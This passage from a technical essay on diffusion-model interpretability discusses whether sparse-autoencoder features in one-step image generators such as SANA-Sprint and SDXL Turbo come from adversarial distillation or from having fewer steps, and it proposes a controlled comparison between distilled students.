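- **Nitro-1-PixArt** uses AMD's own version of latent adversarial diffusion distillation, or LADD. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* explains that a LADD discriminator works with features from a pretrained diffusion model, whereas the discriminator for SDXL Turbo judges finished pixels. The training pictures came from PixArt-Sigma itself, so the model learned to match another generator's output rather than photographs.
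- **SANA-Sprint** combines LADD with consistency distillation, which teaches a student to jump from any point on a denoising path to the end of that path.

An adversarial loss is a common way to get good pictures from a diffusion model in a single step. Sauer and colleagues found that other fast methods often gave blurry results even with four steps. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024), which introduced LADD, compares it with consistency distillation on the same student model. LADD did much better after one training run than consistency distillation did after a search for its best settings, although that search may not have been thorough enough. Anyone who picks a good one-step model is therefore likely to get one that was trained against a discriminator. The choice of such a model isn't evidence that GAN-like training makes diffusion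 models easier to interpret.

Evidence also suggests that the useful features come from the original diffusion model. All three students have the architecture of an ordinary diffusion model and started from its weights. SAEs trained on SDXL Turbo also worked on SDXL, which had no adversarial training. Xu and colleagues reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries on the many-step SANA, where single features came about as close to the dense direction's gain as they had in SANA-Sprint. If a discriminator had created these features, they should have worked much worse in the teacher.

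The choice of one-step models is better evidence that multiple steps are inconvenient. Surkov and colleagues say that SDXL Turbo was convenient to analyse because it is fairly compact, needs few steps and has a small number of naturally separate parts. But going from 20 steps to one removes both the changes over time and most of the computation, so this choice doesn't show which of the two was the obstacle. These researchers may also simply have wanted to study fast models.

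A better comparison would distil one many-step model into two one-step students, one trained with a discriminator and one without. Researchers would then train the same kind of SAE on all three models, allowing the same number of network passes for each. If both students were easier to interpret than the original, the likely reason would be the number of steps. If only the student trained with a discriminator were easier, the likely reason would be adversarial training. The students would need to produce images of similar quality, since otherwise a difference in features might only reflect a difference in image quality.

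Researchers can also train SAEs on models with many steps, as Tinaz and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Yeung and colleagues all did. Two of these teams used the steps to find out when a layout or a new object enters the picture, which they could not have learned from a one-step model.
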